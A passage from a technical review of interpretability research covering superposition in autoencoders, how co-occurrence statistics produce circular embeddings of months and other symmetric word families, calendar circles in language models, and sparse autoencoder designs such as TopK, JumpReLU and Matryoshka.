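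A narrow layer favours shared directions even without weight decay. As the width falls, directions of length 1 overlap more, so a few active features can produce interference as large as the signal. A ReLU and a bias can't separate the two reliably. The PCA solution also gets worse, but it loses the lowest-variance directions first.

Networks can combine both methods. When the covariance matrix is only approximately low-rank, the shared directions leave some error, which can produce positive outputs for inactive features. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove these false positives.

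### A test with twelve features in a cycle

Prieto and colleagues first tested these ideas on artificial data in which twelve yes-or-no features formed a cycle, like the months. For each sample, they picked a point on a circle and switched on each feature with a probability that fell with its distance from the point. With the settings they list, about four features are active at a time. Features on opposite sides of the circle are active together in about 0.5% of samples, compared with the 13% expected if they were independent.

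Autoencoders with and without a ReLU were trained at different widths. The linear ones learned the principal subspace, so at small widths their feature directions formed a circle. The ReLU autoencoders learned the same structure below a width of 6, but from 6 to 10 they represented the features as pairs of opposite directions. At a width of 12, each feature had its own dimension, and the cycle was no longer visible in the weights.

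The change at width 6 makes sense because six dimensions can hold the twelve month features as six opposite pairs. Opposite months are almost anticorrelated in Elhage and colleagues' sense, so the ReLU can filter out nearly all of their interference. With fewer than six dimensions, the pairs cannot each have their own dimension.

Prieto and colleagues repeated the test with correlations based on a figure of eight and on a sphere. The linear and ReLU networks again had similar weights at widths of 2 and 3 but differed in wider layers.

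### Autoencoders trained on real text

To study more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built a dataset called Bag-of-Words Superposition. A bag of words records which words a passage contains but not their order. They used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covered 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each feature was the presence of one word, so the features were known in advance, unlike those of a language model. They trained the ReLU autoencoder on about 1.6 million samples and held out 180,000 for validation.

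With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Both changes fit the argument about the weight norm.

Even words that the network represented inaccurately, with an explained variance below 0.3, formed meaningful clusters with related words. The network had captured the topics in which these words occur, but not enough information to determine whether each word was present.

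#### Months and "Christmas"

In WikiText, "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". PCA of the features for the twelve months therefore gives a circle. When Prieto and colleagues took the months' feature directions in an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions and projected them onto their first two principal components, the directions formed the same circle. The feature directions for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months those words occur with.

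This arrangement lets "December" add to the readout of "Christmas". If a passage mentions every month, as a table of dates might, the contributions nearly cancel, because directions spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero.

A linear decoder recovered the months with an explained variance of 0.98, and no two months had perpendicular directions, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition. But that definition requires only some overlap, whether or not it helps, so this test can't measure how much of the accuracy came from interference.

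#### The Beatles

A more direct test compares the readout of a word in a real passage with its readout when the word is the only input. For "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members, explained variance was above 0.5 on validation passages but close to zero when each word appeared alone. Interference from other words can therefore improve a readout. It did so for "Beatles" in 81% of the validation samples that contained the word.

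"Christmas" has a longer direction because it is a more frequent word, but its readout was still only 0.2 instead of the correct 1 when it appeared alone. Context brought the readout closer to 1 in, again, 81% of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context words such as "barometric" improved the readout in every sample.

The network also needs to avoid outputting "Beatles" whenever a passage is about pop music in Liverpool. Prieto and colleagues found that the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the output when the context suggested the word but the word was absent. This suppression also tends to make the network miss the word when it appears in an unusual context. With constructive interference, the network therefore infers the word partly from context, and it fails when the context is misleading.

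#### How many words a linear decoder can read

In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classified words by the kind of decoder that could recover them, using a threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, and another 4,073 were in nonlinear superposition. The remaining 5,405 presumably fell below the threshold with both decoders.

These numbers do not measure how many words benefit from constructive interference. A very frequent word can be linearly readable because it has a dimension almost to itself. A word that needs the ReLU may also depend on its context, as "Beatles" shows. The comparison between real passages and isolated words is better evidence for the mechanism, but Prieto and colleagues report it in detail for only a few examples.

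The width at which the arrangement changed also differed between groups of words. At small widths, both the months and the first ten Roman numerals had ordered structures. As the width increased, the directions for the months became almost perpendicular to each other, while those for the numerals, which are less frequent, still overlapped. A single layer can therefore represent common features in nearly perpendicular directions while rarer ones overlap.

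Using a longer passage for each sample strengthened the shared structure. More words were active at once, but it took fewer principal components to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the autoencoder's output.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles when they used a second collection of web text, and when they trained a small transformer to list the words that had appeared so far in a passage. The transformer result shows that the clusters and circles do not depend on the autoencoder's architecture. But the transformer was still trained to reconstruct a bag of words, so it is weaker evidence about networks trained to predict the next word.

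### Why the two sets of experiments differ

The covariance matrices in the two sets of experiments have different eigenvalues. The top sixth of the principal directions holds 17% of the variance for independent features of equal variance, about 29% for Elhage and colleagues' three sparse pairs, and about 65% for the twelve features in a cycle.

In the pairs, the difference between two partners still accounts for a substantial share of the variance, and PCA can discard that difference only by giving both partners the same direction. Prieto and colleagues make this point about the earlier experiments. In the cycle, two dimensions are enough to give all twelve features different directions and capture most of their variance. Text is more like the cycle than the pairs, because each word has weaker correlations with many others.

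The width of the layer determines how many directions of variance the network can represent, starting with the largest. If the layer is narrow and a few directions hold most of the variance, the better solution is for features to share those directions. If the layer is wider, the network can reduce the remaining error by separating features, and a ReLU lets it do this even when there are fewer dimensions than features. Weight decay increases the width at which the network switches from sharing to separating.

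The spectrum and the width explain the main contrast between the experiments, but they do not determine the arrangement on their own. Density also matters because it affects how well the ReLU can filter interference, and datasets with the same covariance matrix can have different densities.

The arrangement also does not always show why features share dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, between unrelated features that rarely occur together (such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra"), from structural interference, which reflects a real relation in the data (such as that between the days of the week). But they illustrate a real relation, between "rock", "paper" and "scissors", with a triangle, and three independent sparse features form the same shape in the toy model. Telling the two kinds apart therefore requires checking which features occur together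 as well as the angles between them. Even this may not be enough when a layer stores continuous quantities, which can form circles without any correlation in the inputs.

### Tied weights, word features and missing theory

All the autoencoders above have tied weights. With separate weights, the angles between the directions in W are less informative about interference, as the "cat" and "happy" example in the first section showed. For uncorrelated features in directions of length 1 that are spread evenly over the layer, Shi and colleagues show that the best separate linear decoder has an error m/d times that of the tied one. With ten times as many features as dimensions, the separate decoder has a tenth of the error with the same encoder.

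Separate encoder and decoder weights do not always lead to a different arrangement. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small classifiers with a narrow layer and separate weights. The decoder's direction for each class was still close to the encoder's.

These classifiers also provide evidence that the data constrain how features are arranged. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations between inputs and tested whether an attack designed for one network also fooled others. As the networks' feature geometry became more similar, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98%. At least for small networks trained on artificial data, this result supports Elhage and colleagues' expectation that correlation influences which features share dimensions in different networks.

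Treating the presence of a word as a feature is another simplification. It lets researchers check the results against known features, but a language model also has to represent grammar, the meanings of ambiguous words and whatever else helps it predict text. The model may not need to retain every word of a passage, so a feature that matters little for prediction could get less space there than in an autoencoder whose loss counts every word equally.

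The theory is also incomplete. The PCA solution is exact for linear autoencoders, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove their guarantees for random combinations of sparse features that are active independently of one another. Neither result covers a ReLU network whose features are both sparse and correlated. Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when constructive interference or filtering dominates, and in their networks both can contribute to the readout of a single word.

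## How co-occurrence in text shapes the geometry of representations

The autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues learned to reproduce their inputs, whereas a language model learns to predict text. Word embeddings are a simple example of learning by prediction, because their training depends only on which words appear near each other. Their geometry can therefore be calculated from counts of these co-occurrences, and the calculation places the months in a circle, as in the autoencoders. Language models also represent months and weekdays in circles, but another possible explanation for theirs is that a circle is useful for arithmetic with dates.

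### Word embeddings as matrix factorisation

Word2vec goes through a text and pairs each word with its contexts, the words within a few positions on either side. Every word has two vectors, one for use as a word and one for use as a context. In skip-gram with negative sampling, a version of word2vec, training raises the inner product of the word's word vector and the context's context vector for each pair found in the text, and lowers it for k randomly drawn pairs.

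Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this procedure computes. Let n(w, c) be the number of times word w occurs with context c, n(w) and n(c) their separate totals, and n the number of all pairs. If x is the inner product for w and c, this pair contributes

n(w, c) log σ(x) + k [n(w) n(c)/n] log σ(−x)

to the quantity that training maximises, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The first term rises with x and the second falls. If the vectors have enough dimensions for every inner product to vary freely, the maximum is at

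x = log[n(w, c) n / (n(w) n(c))] − log k

The first part of this expression is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the context. It is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would by chance. The table gives an invented example.

| Word | Times near "snow" | Times near "beach" | Total | PMI with "snow" | PMI with "beach" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
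| December | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.41 | −0.69 |
| August | 10 | 30 | 40 | −0.69 | 0.41 |
| Tuesday | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 | | |

By chance, "December" would occur near "snow" 40 × 60/120 = 20 times. It does so 30 times, so the PMI is log 1.5, or 0.41. With k = 5, the trained inner product would be 0.41 − 1.61 = −1.20.

Word2vec factorises a table of shifted pointwise mutual information (PMI) values into a table of word vectors and a table of context vectors, without ever constructing the PMI table. PMI is based on a ratio, so unlike a covariance, it does not shrink just because both words are rare.

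With fewer dimensions, the factorisation is only approximate. Training then fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones, whereas an SVD of the same table weights all entries equally. Levy and Goldberg trained embeddings with 100 to 1,000 dimensions on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, and the training objective still differed from its best possible value by 6 to 39%. The PMI formula is therefore best seen as a training target that real embeddings only partly reach.

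### Why a cycle in the text gives a circle

PMI is minus infinity for words that never occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a similar measure that stays between −2 and 2:

M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j) / (P_ij + P_iP_j)

P_ij is the probability of words i and j occurring together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. For "December" and "snow" above, this gives 0.40 instead of 0.41. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of M and scales each by the square root of the absolute value of its eigenvalue. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings have enough dimensions, the inner product of two word vectors equals the corresponding entry of M.

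The geometry of a group of words then depends on the eigenvectors of their part of M. Karkada and colleagues assume that each entry in this part depends only on the distance between the two words along some scale, such as the number of months between them. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount along the scale leaves the entry unchanged.

The four seasons are the smallest useful example. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones:

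| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Autumn | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Winter | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves that fit a whole number of times into the cycle:

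| Eigenvector | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Sine | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The values of M affect only the eigenvalues. PCA subtracts the average vector, which removes the constant wave. The cosine and sine become the first two components and place the seasons at (0.84, 0), (0, 0.84), (−0.84, 0) and (0, −0.84), evenly spaced around a circle. The alternating wave adds a third coordinate of 0.32 for spring and autumn and −0.32 for summer and winter, which bends the circle into a saddle.

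For the twelve months, the waves repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the interval between two months, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e every three months, their formula for many evenly spaced words gives the twice-yearly waves about a third of the variance of the yearly ones. A plot of the first two components therefore looks like a circle, and further components add ripples.

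Years don't form a cycle, so the same assumption gives them an open curve. Its components are still waves, but they don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range. A sum of enough slow waves approximates a straight line, so a linear readout can recover a word's position on the scale, such as the year it names. Using more components makes the readout more accurate.

### Tests on text and language models

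Karkada and colleagues counted co-occurrences for the 25,000 most common words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The part of M for the months was close to circulant. Embeddings computed from the full matrix placed the months in a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 on an open curve. When they treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates followed the predicted waves.

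"May" was out of place among the months because it is also a common verb, and the curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses more than other periods. The theory usually failed to predict the absolute size of the components. The full M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, which contradicts the simplest version of the theory. The components' frequencies and relative sizes still matched the theory's predictions.

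Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, showed similar shapes in its activations for months and years. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the misplacement of "May" faded over the layers. For the 48 contiguous US states, the components varied slowly across the map, as a two-dimensional symmetry predicts. Co-occurrence is evidently not the only influence on this geometry. The model's strongest component for the states mainly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of the comparison. Years that ended in the same digits also had similar activations, because the model processes numbers one digit at a time.

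#### Removing the months' co-occurrences

In their most surprising test, Karkada and colleagues replaced every co-occurrence between two months with the value expected by chance, which set the entries of M for those pairs to zero. When they recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the other way round. Suppose the probability of word i at time of year t is

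P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − t_i)]

where t_i is the word's own season and g is highest at zero. If words occur independently once t is given, averaging over the year makes the PMI of any two words depend only on the difference between their seasons. The large matrix for all the seasonal words is then circulant. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words, while deleting the months' co-occurrences changes only 144 entries, so the effect of the deletion becomes negligible in a large vocabulary.

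A smaller version of the test, again with no co-occurrence between months, supports this. The twelve months formed a circle when the only other words were ten strongly seasonal ones, but not when the words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

These deletions are good evidence of what causes the circle in word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is that the shapes look similar, since nobody retrained the model on altered text.

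### Other kinds of symmetry

A calendar has a simple symmetry, in which every month moves forward by the same number of steps. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any group of transformations, meaning a set that includes the inverse of each transformation and the combination of any two. If M has the same value for words x and y as for their transformed versions, for every transformation in the group, then the embedding coordinates are functions that depend only on the group, known as the matrix elements of its irreducible representations. The text determines only how strongly each function appears. For the calendar, these functions are sines and cosines.

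The first new example is music, where transposition moves a chord up or down and inversion turns major chords into minor ones and back. Together they connect all 24 major and minor triads. In 371 chorales by Bach, replacing each entry of M with the average over all equivalent pairs of chords still explained 82% of the variation in M. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. The predicted geometry is a pair of interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor chords. In the strongest pair, neighbouring chords are a fifth apart, forming the circle of fifths. The predicted and actual chord vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

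The second example is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found earlier in 2026 that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, which are waves on the surface of a sphere. The three that vary most slowly are the coordinates of a point on the sphere, and the next five vary faster. Storan and colleagues found both sets, in that order, in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the part of the activations that best matched a sphere had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the objects' true positions.

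They also looked for the sphere in text. From 24 astronomy books, they selected four in which objects close in the sky tend to occur together. Embeddings from these books had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. Because the books were chosen for much the same property that the test measured, the result shows that such texts exist, not that they are typical. In a Wikipedia sample 130 times larger, the relation between co-occurrence and distance in the sky was close to zero.

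The musical result has a similar limit. Once M has the symmetry, the theorem guarantees the shape of embeddings computed from M, so the empirical finding is that Bach's chords have the symmetry. For the language models, and for a small transformer trained on chord sequences, Storan and colleagues used similarities between activations in place of M. This shows that the activations have roughly the expected symmetry but does not test whether the training text produced it. They also note that many families of words lack this symmetry.

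### Circles that a language model uses

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders to search for features that occupy several dimensions and can't be split into independent one-dimensional features. A weekday's position on a circle is such a feature, because both coordinates are needed to identify the day.

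A circle suits arithmetic with days and months. Adding four days to Saturday means turning four sevenths of a circle, which leads to Wednesday without a special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle this way by intervening on it while the models solved such problems. They concluded that both models do, and described the circles as the first circular representations with a causal role found in a language model.

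Such interventions can test whether a model computes with a representation, which a plot of activations cannot show. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that a model can represent a cyclic concept in a circle without computing with it. It cites *Arithmetic in the wild* (Feucht and colleagues, 2026), which reports that Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition. How language models do calendar arithmetic is therefore not settled.

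Researchers also disagree about whether positions between the days on the circle represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues reported that the circles represent time continuously, since mentioning an early hour moved a day's representation towards the day before, and a late hour moved it towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the direction of this effect in Llama-3.1-8B but found it small. Clock times moved a weekday's representation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

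The model represented the hour almost entirely in directions nearly perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", Gupta and colleagues moved the activation for "Wednesday" part of the way to the next day, and the predicted hour hardly changed. Moving it the same distance along the part of the late–early difference that lies outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

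When an activation was moved around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, as if the circle consisted of seven separate states. Activations from ordinary web text likewise formed seven clusters, with few activations between them.

Seven separate states fit the co-occurrence theory well, because it predicts the positions of seven words and doesn't require the points between them to mean anything. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the 365 dates could fill in the circle formed by the months because each date was a word with its own co-occurrence statistics.

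### Geometry that comes from the task

The months in the bag-of-words autoencoder formed a circle because of their correlations. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on uncorrelated inputs, and these networks still learned circles and maps. To explain this, they distinguish two kinds of feature.

A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can read from the representation, such as whether the current word is "cat". These features don't have to be arranged in any particular way. If they form a recognisable shape, Prieto and colleagues attribute it to correlations between the features and to the layer having too few dimensions for the number of features.

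A value-coding feature is a continuous quantity that a linear map can read from the representation:

v(x) ≈ a·h(x) + b

Here x is the input, h(x) is its hidden vector, and the vector a and the number b are fixed. For example, if a layer represents both latitude and longitude, plotting cities by these two values gives a map, because they are map coordinates.

The number of features in a network depends on what its later layers need. Suppose a network represents a thousand cities in fifty dimensions, and the later layers need only the cities' coordinates. The network then has two features, which fit in fifty dimensions without superposition, even though it seems to have a thousand overlapping feature directions.

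One experiment used addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around after 112 as hours do after 12. The network gave each number from 0 to 112 a 100-dimensional vector, and passed the vectors of two numbers through three hidden layers to predict their sum. The other experiment used the 1,000 most populous US cities. The network received two cities and predicted which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. In both experiments, each pair appeared at most once across the training and validation data, so no two inputs occurred together unusually often.

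The first network learned sines and cosines of the numbers, multiplied by certain frequencies. These are useful because of the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

which gives the wave for the sum from the waves for the two numbers. In the second network, Prieto and colleagues trained a linear readout on the coordinates of some cities and applied it to others. It explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the new cities.

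To check whether the networks used these values, the researchers removed different parts of the number and city vectors. To keep only the directions that coded the values, they replaced more than 90% of the dimensions with their averages.

| Part of the vectors kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.94% | 100.00% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.16% | 93.99% |
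| Everything except the value-coding directions | 22.43% | 3.11% |

Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for eight equally common directions and 0.9% of the time for 113 possible sums. The value-coding directions are therefore nearly sufficient for both tasks, and the networks fail without them. Because the inputs were uncorrelated, correlation between them can't explain the circles and the map.

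### Telling the two explanations apart

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape that features form matches the pattern in which they occur together. The circle of months does match, since neighbouring months on it also tend to occur together in text. The numbers in modular addition have no such statistics to match, so their circle must come from the task.

The experiment without co-occurrences between months shows that this check has to include other features. Someone who counted only how often the months occurred together in the altered matrix would find no correlation and might conclude that the circle came from a task, when it came from how the months co-occur with other words, such as "ski".

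Linear decoding can't distinguish between the explanations, because the definition of value-coding above covers what a readout can recover but not why the network represents it. For example, years can be decoded linearly from word embeddings that depend only on co-occurrence, so they meet the definition even though no task required arithmetic with them.

A representation whose shape matches co-occurrence statistics may still be useful to the model. Where the shape comes from and whether later layers use it are separate questions, and interventions test only the second. In language models that represent weekdays and months in a circle, the text statistics could produce the circle early in training, and the model could then use it to add days, which would make training more likely to preserve it.

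The two explanations are also harder to separate in a language model than in these experiments. In the city network, the inputs and answers are separate, so the inputs can be uncorrelated while the answers depend on position. A language model's answers are the next words of the text, so learning which words occur together is part of its task. A clearer test would be to train language models on text in which neither the months nor the seasonal words follow the calendar, but that still contains date arithmetic problems. If the circle still appeared, the arithmetic would be enough to produce it.

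## How sparse autoencoders estimate the features of a trained network

Someone studying a trained language model can observe only the hidden vectors h, and must estimate both the feature directions and the feature values from them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by learning to reconstruct each hidden vector from a few directions in a large dictionary.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers first run the model on a large collection of text and record h at one layer for each token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual stream of two small Pythia models, where it has 512 or 1,024 dimensions. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the residual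 stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic.

The SAE has one hidden layer of K latents, where K is usually larger than m. It computes

z_k = ReLU(u_k·h + b_k)

ĥ = z₁D₁ + … + z_K D_K + c

The encoder computes latent k by taking the dot product of the hidden vector with a vector u_k, adding a bias b_k and applying a ReLU. The bias sets how large the dot product must be for the latent to be positive. The decoder multiplies each latent by its dictionary direction D_k, sums the results and adds a constant vector c.

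The names can be confusing because the SAE's encoder, like the decoders in earlier sections, estimates feature values from h, while the SAE's decoder approximates the network's own encoder W. If training succeeds, each D_k is close to some feature direction w_i, and z_k is close to that feature's value.

Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_K)

The first term makes the reconstruction accurate, and the second, the L1 penalty, makes the activations sparse. Accuracy alone would not favour the right dictionary. In a plane, for example, the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every point exactly, whatever the features are.

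Sparse autoencoders, like sparse coding, need a limit on the lengths of the directions. Cunningham and colleagues fixed every length at 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each latent in the penalty by the length of its direction. Cunningham and colleagues also tied the weights, so that u_k = D_k, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the one that represents it. Tying the weights also halved the memory needed. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but they saw some loss on the activations of MLP sublayers, the parts of a transformer that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. Separate weights allow u_k to avoid interference, as the readout vectors for "cat" and "happy" did in the first section.

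### An example with three directions

Take the triangle from the toy model, in which three features have unit directions 120° apart in a plane:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

An SAE with the correct dictionary, tied weights and no biases gives these results when the active features have value 1:

| Active features | h | Readouts before the ReLU | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
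| First | (1, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) | h |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) | h/2 |

The latents equal the toy model's outputs, which are exact for one active feature and half the true values for two.

Now suppose that the three features are equally frequent and exactly one is active at a time. The average of h is then zero, and its covariance matrix is

⅓(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ) = ½I

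where I is the identity matrix. The variance is ½ in every direction, so PCA finds no preferred axis.

The L1 penalty selects the right directions. Every hidden vector in this example has length 1. A sum of unit directions with non-negative coefficients can't be longer than the sum of the coefficients, so the latents in an exact reconstruction must add up to at least 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if every active latent points along the hidden vector h. The dictionary can reach this minimum for all three inputs only if it contains w₁, w₂ and w₃. The four directions along the axes also reconstruct all three inputs, but their latents add up to 1.24 on average.

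### Deciding which latents fire

The L1 penalty lowers the values of the latents that stay active, which researchers call shrinkage. If one feature with value f is active and the SAE has the right direction for it, the loss is (f − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = f − λ/2, or at z = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a feature with value 1 gets an estimate of 0.9, and a feature with value 0.05 gets 0. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) compares shrinkage to an effect that Tibshirani described in 1996 for regression with the same penalty.

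The Gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and penalises only the first calculation. According to Shi and colleagues, it often needed about half as many active latents for the same accuracy, but most of the gain came from better directions rather than from removing shrinkage.

Other designs replace the L1 penalty with a different rule for choosing which latents are active. The table shows the results of four rules on invented readouts for two texts. The first text has three active features and the second has one. The remaining readouts, all 0.2 or less, are interference.

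| Rule | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts | (1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3) |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.3 | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK, two latents per text | (1.0, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK, two latents per text on average | (1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 | (1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |

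TopK keeps the k largest readouts and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it avoids shrinkage, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents instead of searching for a suitable λ. But it gives every input the same number of active latents, so in the table it drops an active feature from the first text and keeps interference in the second.

BatchTopK solves this problem by choosing the largest readouts across a whole batch of inputs. This fixes the number of active latents per input only on average, so inputs with more features can have more active latents.

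JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. It keeps readouts above the threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero, whereas a negative bias with a ReLU lowers every readout it keeps. Training penalises L0, the number of active latents. L0 changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training uses an approximate gradient called a straight-through estimator. Unlike with BatchTopK, an input's latents do not depend on the rest of the batch, but the researcher again has to tune a penalty to reach a given L0.

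### Dead latents

A ReLU latent whose readout is negative on every input has a gradient of zero, so training on the loss above can't revive it. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this measure, about 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The number of usable directions therefore grows more slowly than the size of the dictionary.

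One remedy is to give dead latents new random directions from time to time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which applied TopK to GPT-4, instead uses an auxiliary loss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes out a version of this loss for its own architecture. At each step, the method takes the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct, r = h − ĥ, and selects the dead latents with the largest readouts. It then trains them to minimise

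‖r − Σ z_k D_k‖²

where the sum runs over the selected latents. The method treats r as a fixed target, so this loss does not change the latents that already work.

Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in very wide TopK SAEs without countermeasures. With the auxiliary loss and each u_k initialised to D_k, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents. This shows that most of the latents fire, but not that each one represents a feature of the model.

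### Reconstructing with part of the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs address a problem that comes from the sparsity objective itself. A single latent for "golden retriever" is cheaper than two latents for "dog" and the breed, so a wide SAE may use specialised latents where a general one should fire. (The section on correlated features explains this in detail.) A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and requires the first few to reconstruct h without the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the loss as

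Σ_M ‖h − ĥ_M‖²

plus any sparsity penalty, where ĥ_M is the reconstruction from the first M latents and the sum runs over several values of M, up to the full dictionary. The early latents contribute to every term, so they lower the loss most if they represent common, general properties.

*SynthSAEBench* compares these designs on artificial activations with known features. The data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is, and features are also correlated in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because they believe that SAEs for language models also have too few latents to match the number of features.

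Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, although their reconstructions were poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well, as their similar rules would suggest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature using the F1 score, which is 1 if the latent fires exactly when that feature is active. The best Matryoshka SAEs averaged about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout could recover most of the information.

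*SAEBench* (2025) compares over 200 SAEs trained on language models, with similar results. Matryoshka SAEs did well at detecting and separating concepts despite worse scores on the traditional measures, so reconstruction error is a poor basis for choosing between designs.

### Relation to sparse coding and NMF

An SAE with an L1 penalty has the same objective as sparse coding. Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients separately for each activation, while an SAE learns a single encoder that approximates them in one pass, which is called amortised inference. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as sparse coding with amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the SAE's solution and the best one. It is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

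An SAE also resembles NMF because its latents are non-negative. But its dictionary can contain negative entries, which it needs to reconstruct negative activations. Two directions can therefore partly or completely cancel each other, which can't happen in NMF.

Requiring non-negative latents still affects the result. When the first two features in the three-direction example are both active, h equals −w₃. A method that allowed negative coefficients could reconstruct h with a coefficient of −1 on the third direction, and this would have a lower L1 penalty than the correct code, (1, 1, 0). With non-negative coefficients, the correct code has the lowest penalty of all exact reconstructions.

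### The cost of a one-pass encoder

The SAE in the example returned (½, ½, 0) for this input, although sparse coding could find (1, 1, 0). O'Neill and colleagues proved that if features outnumber dimensions and any two can be active together, no encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU returns the exact values for every combination.

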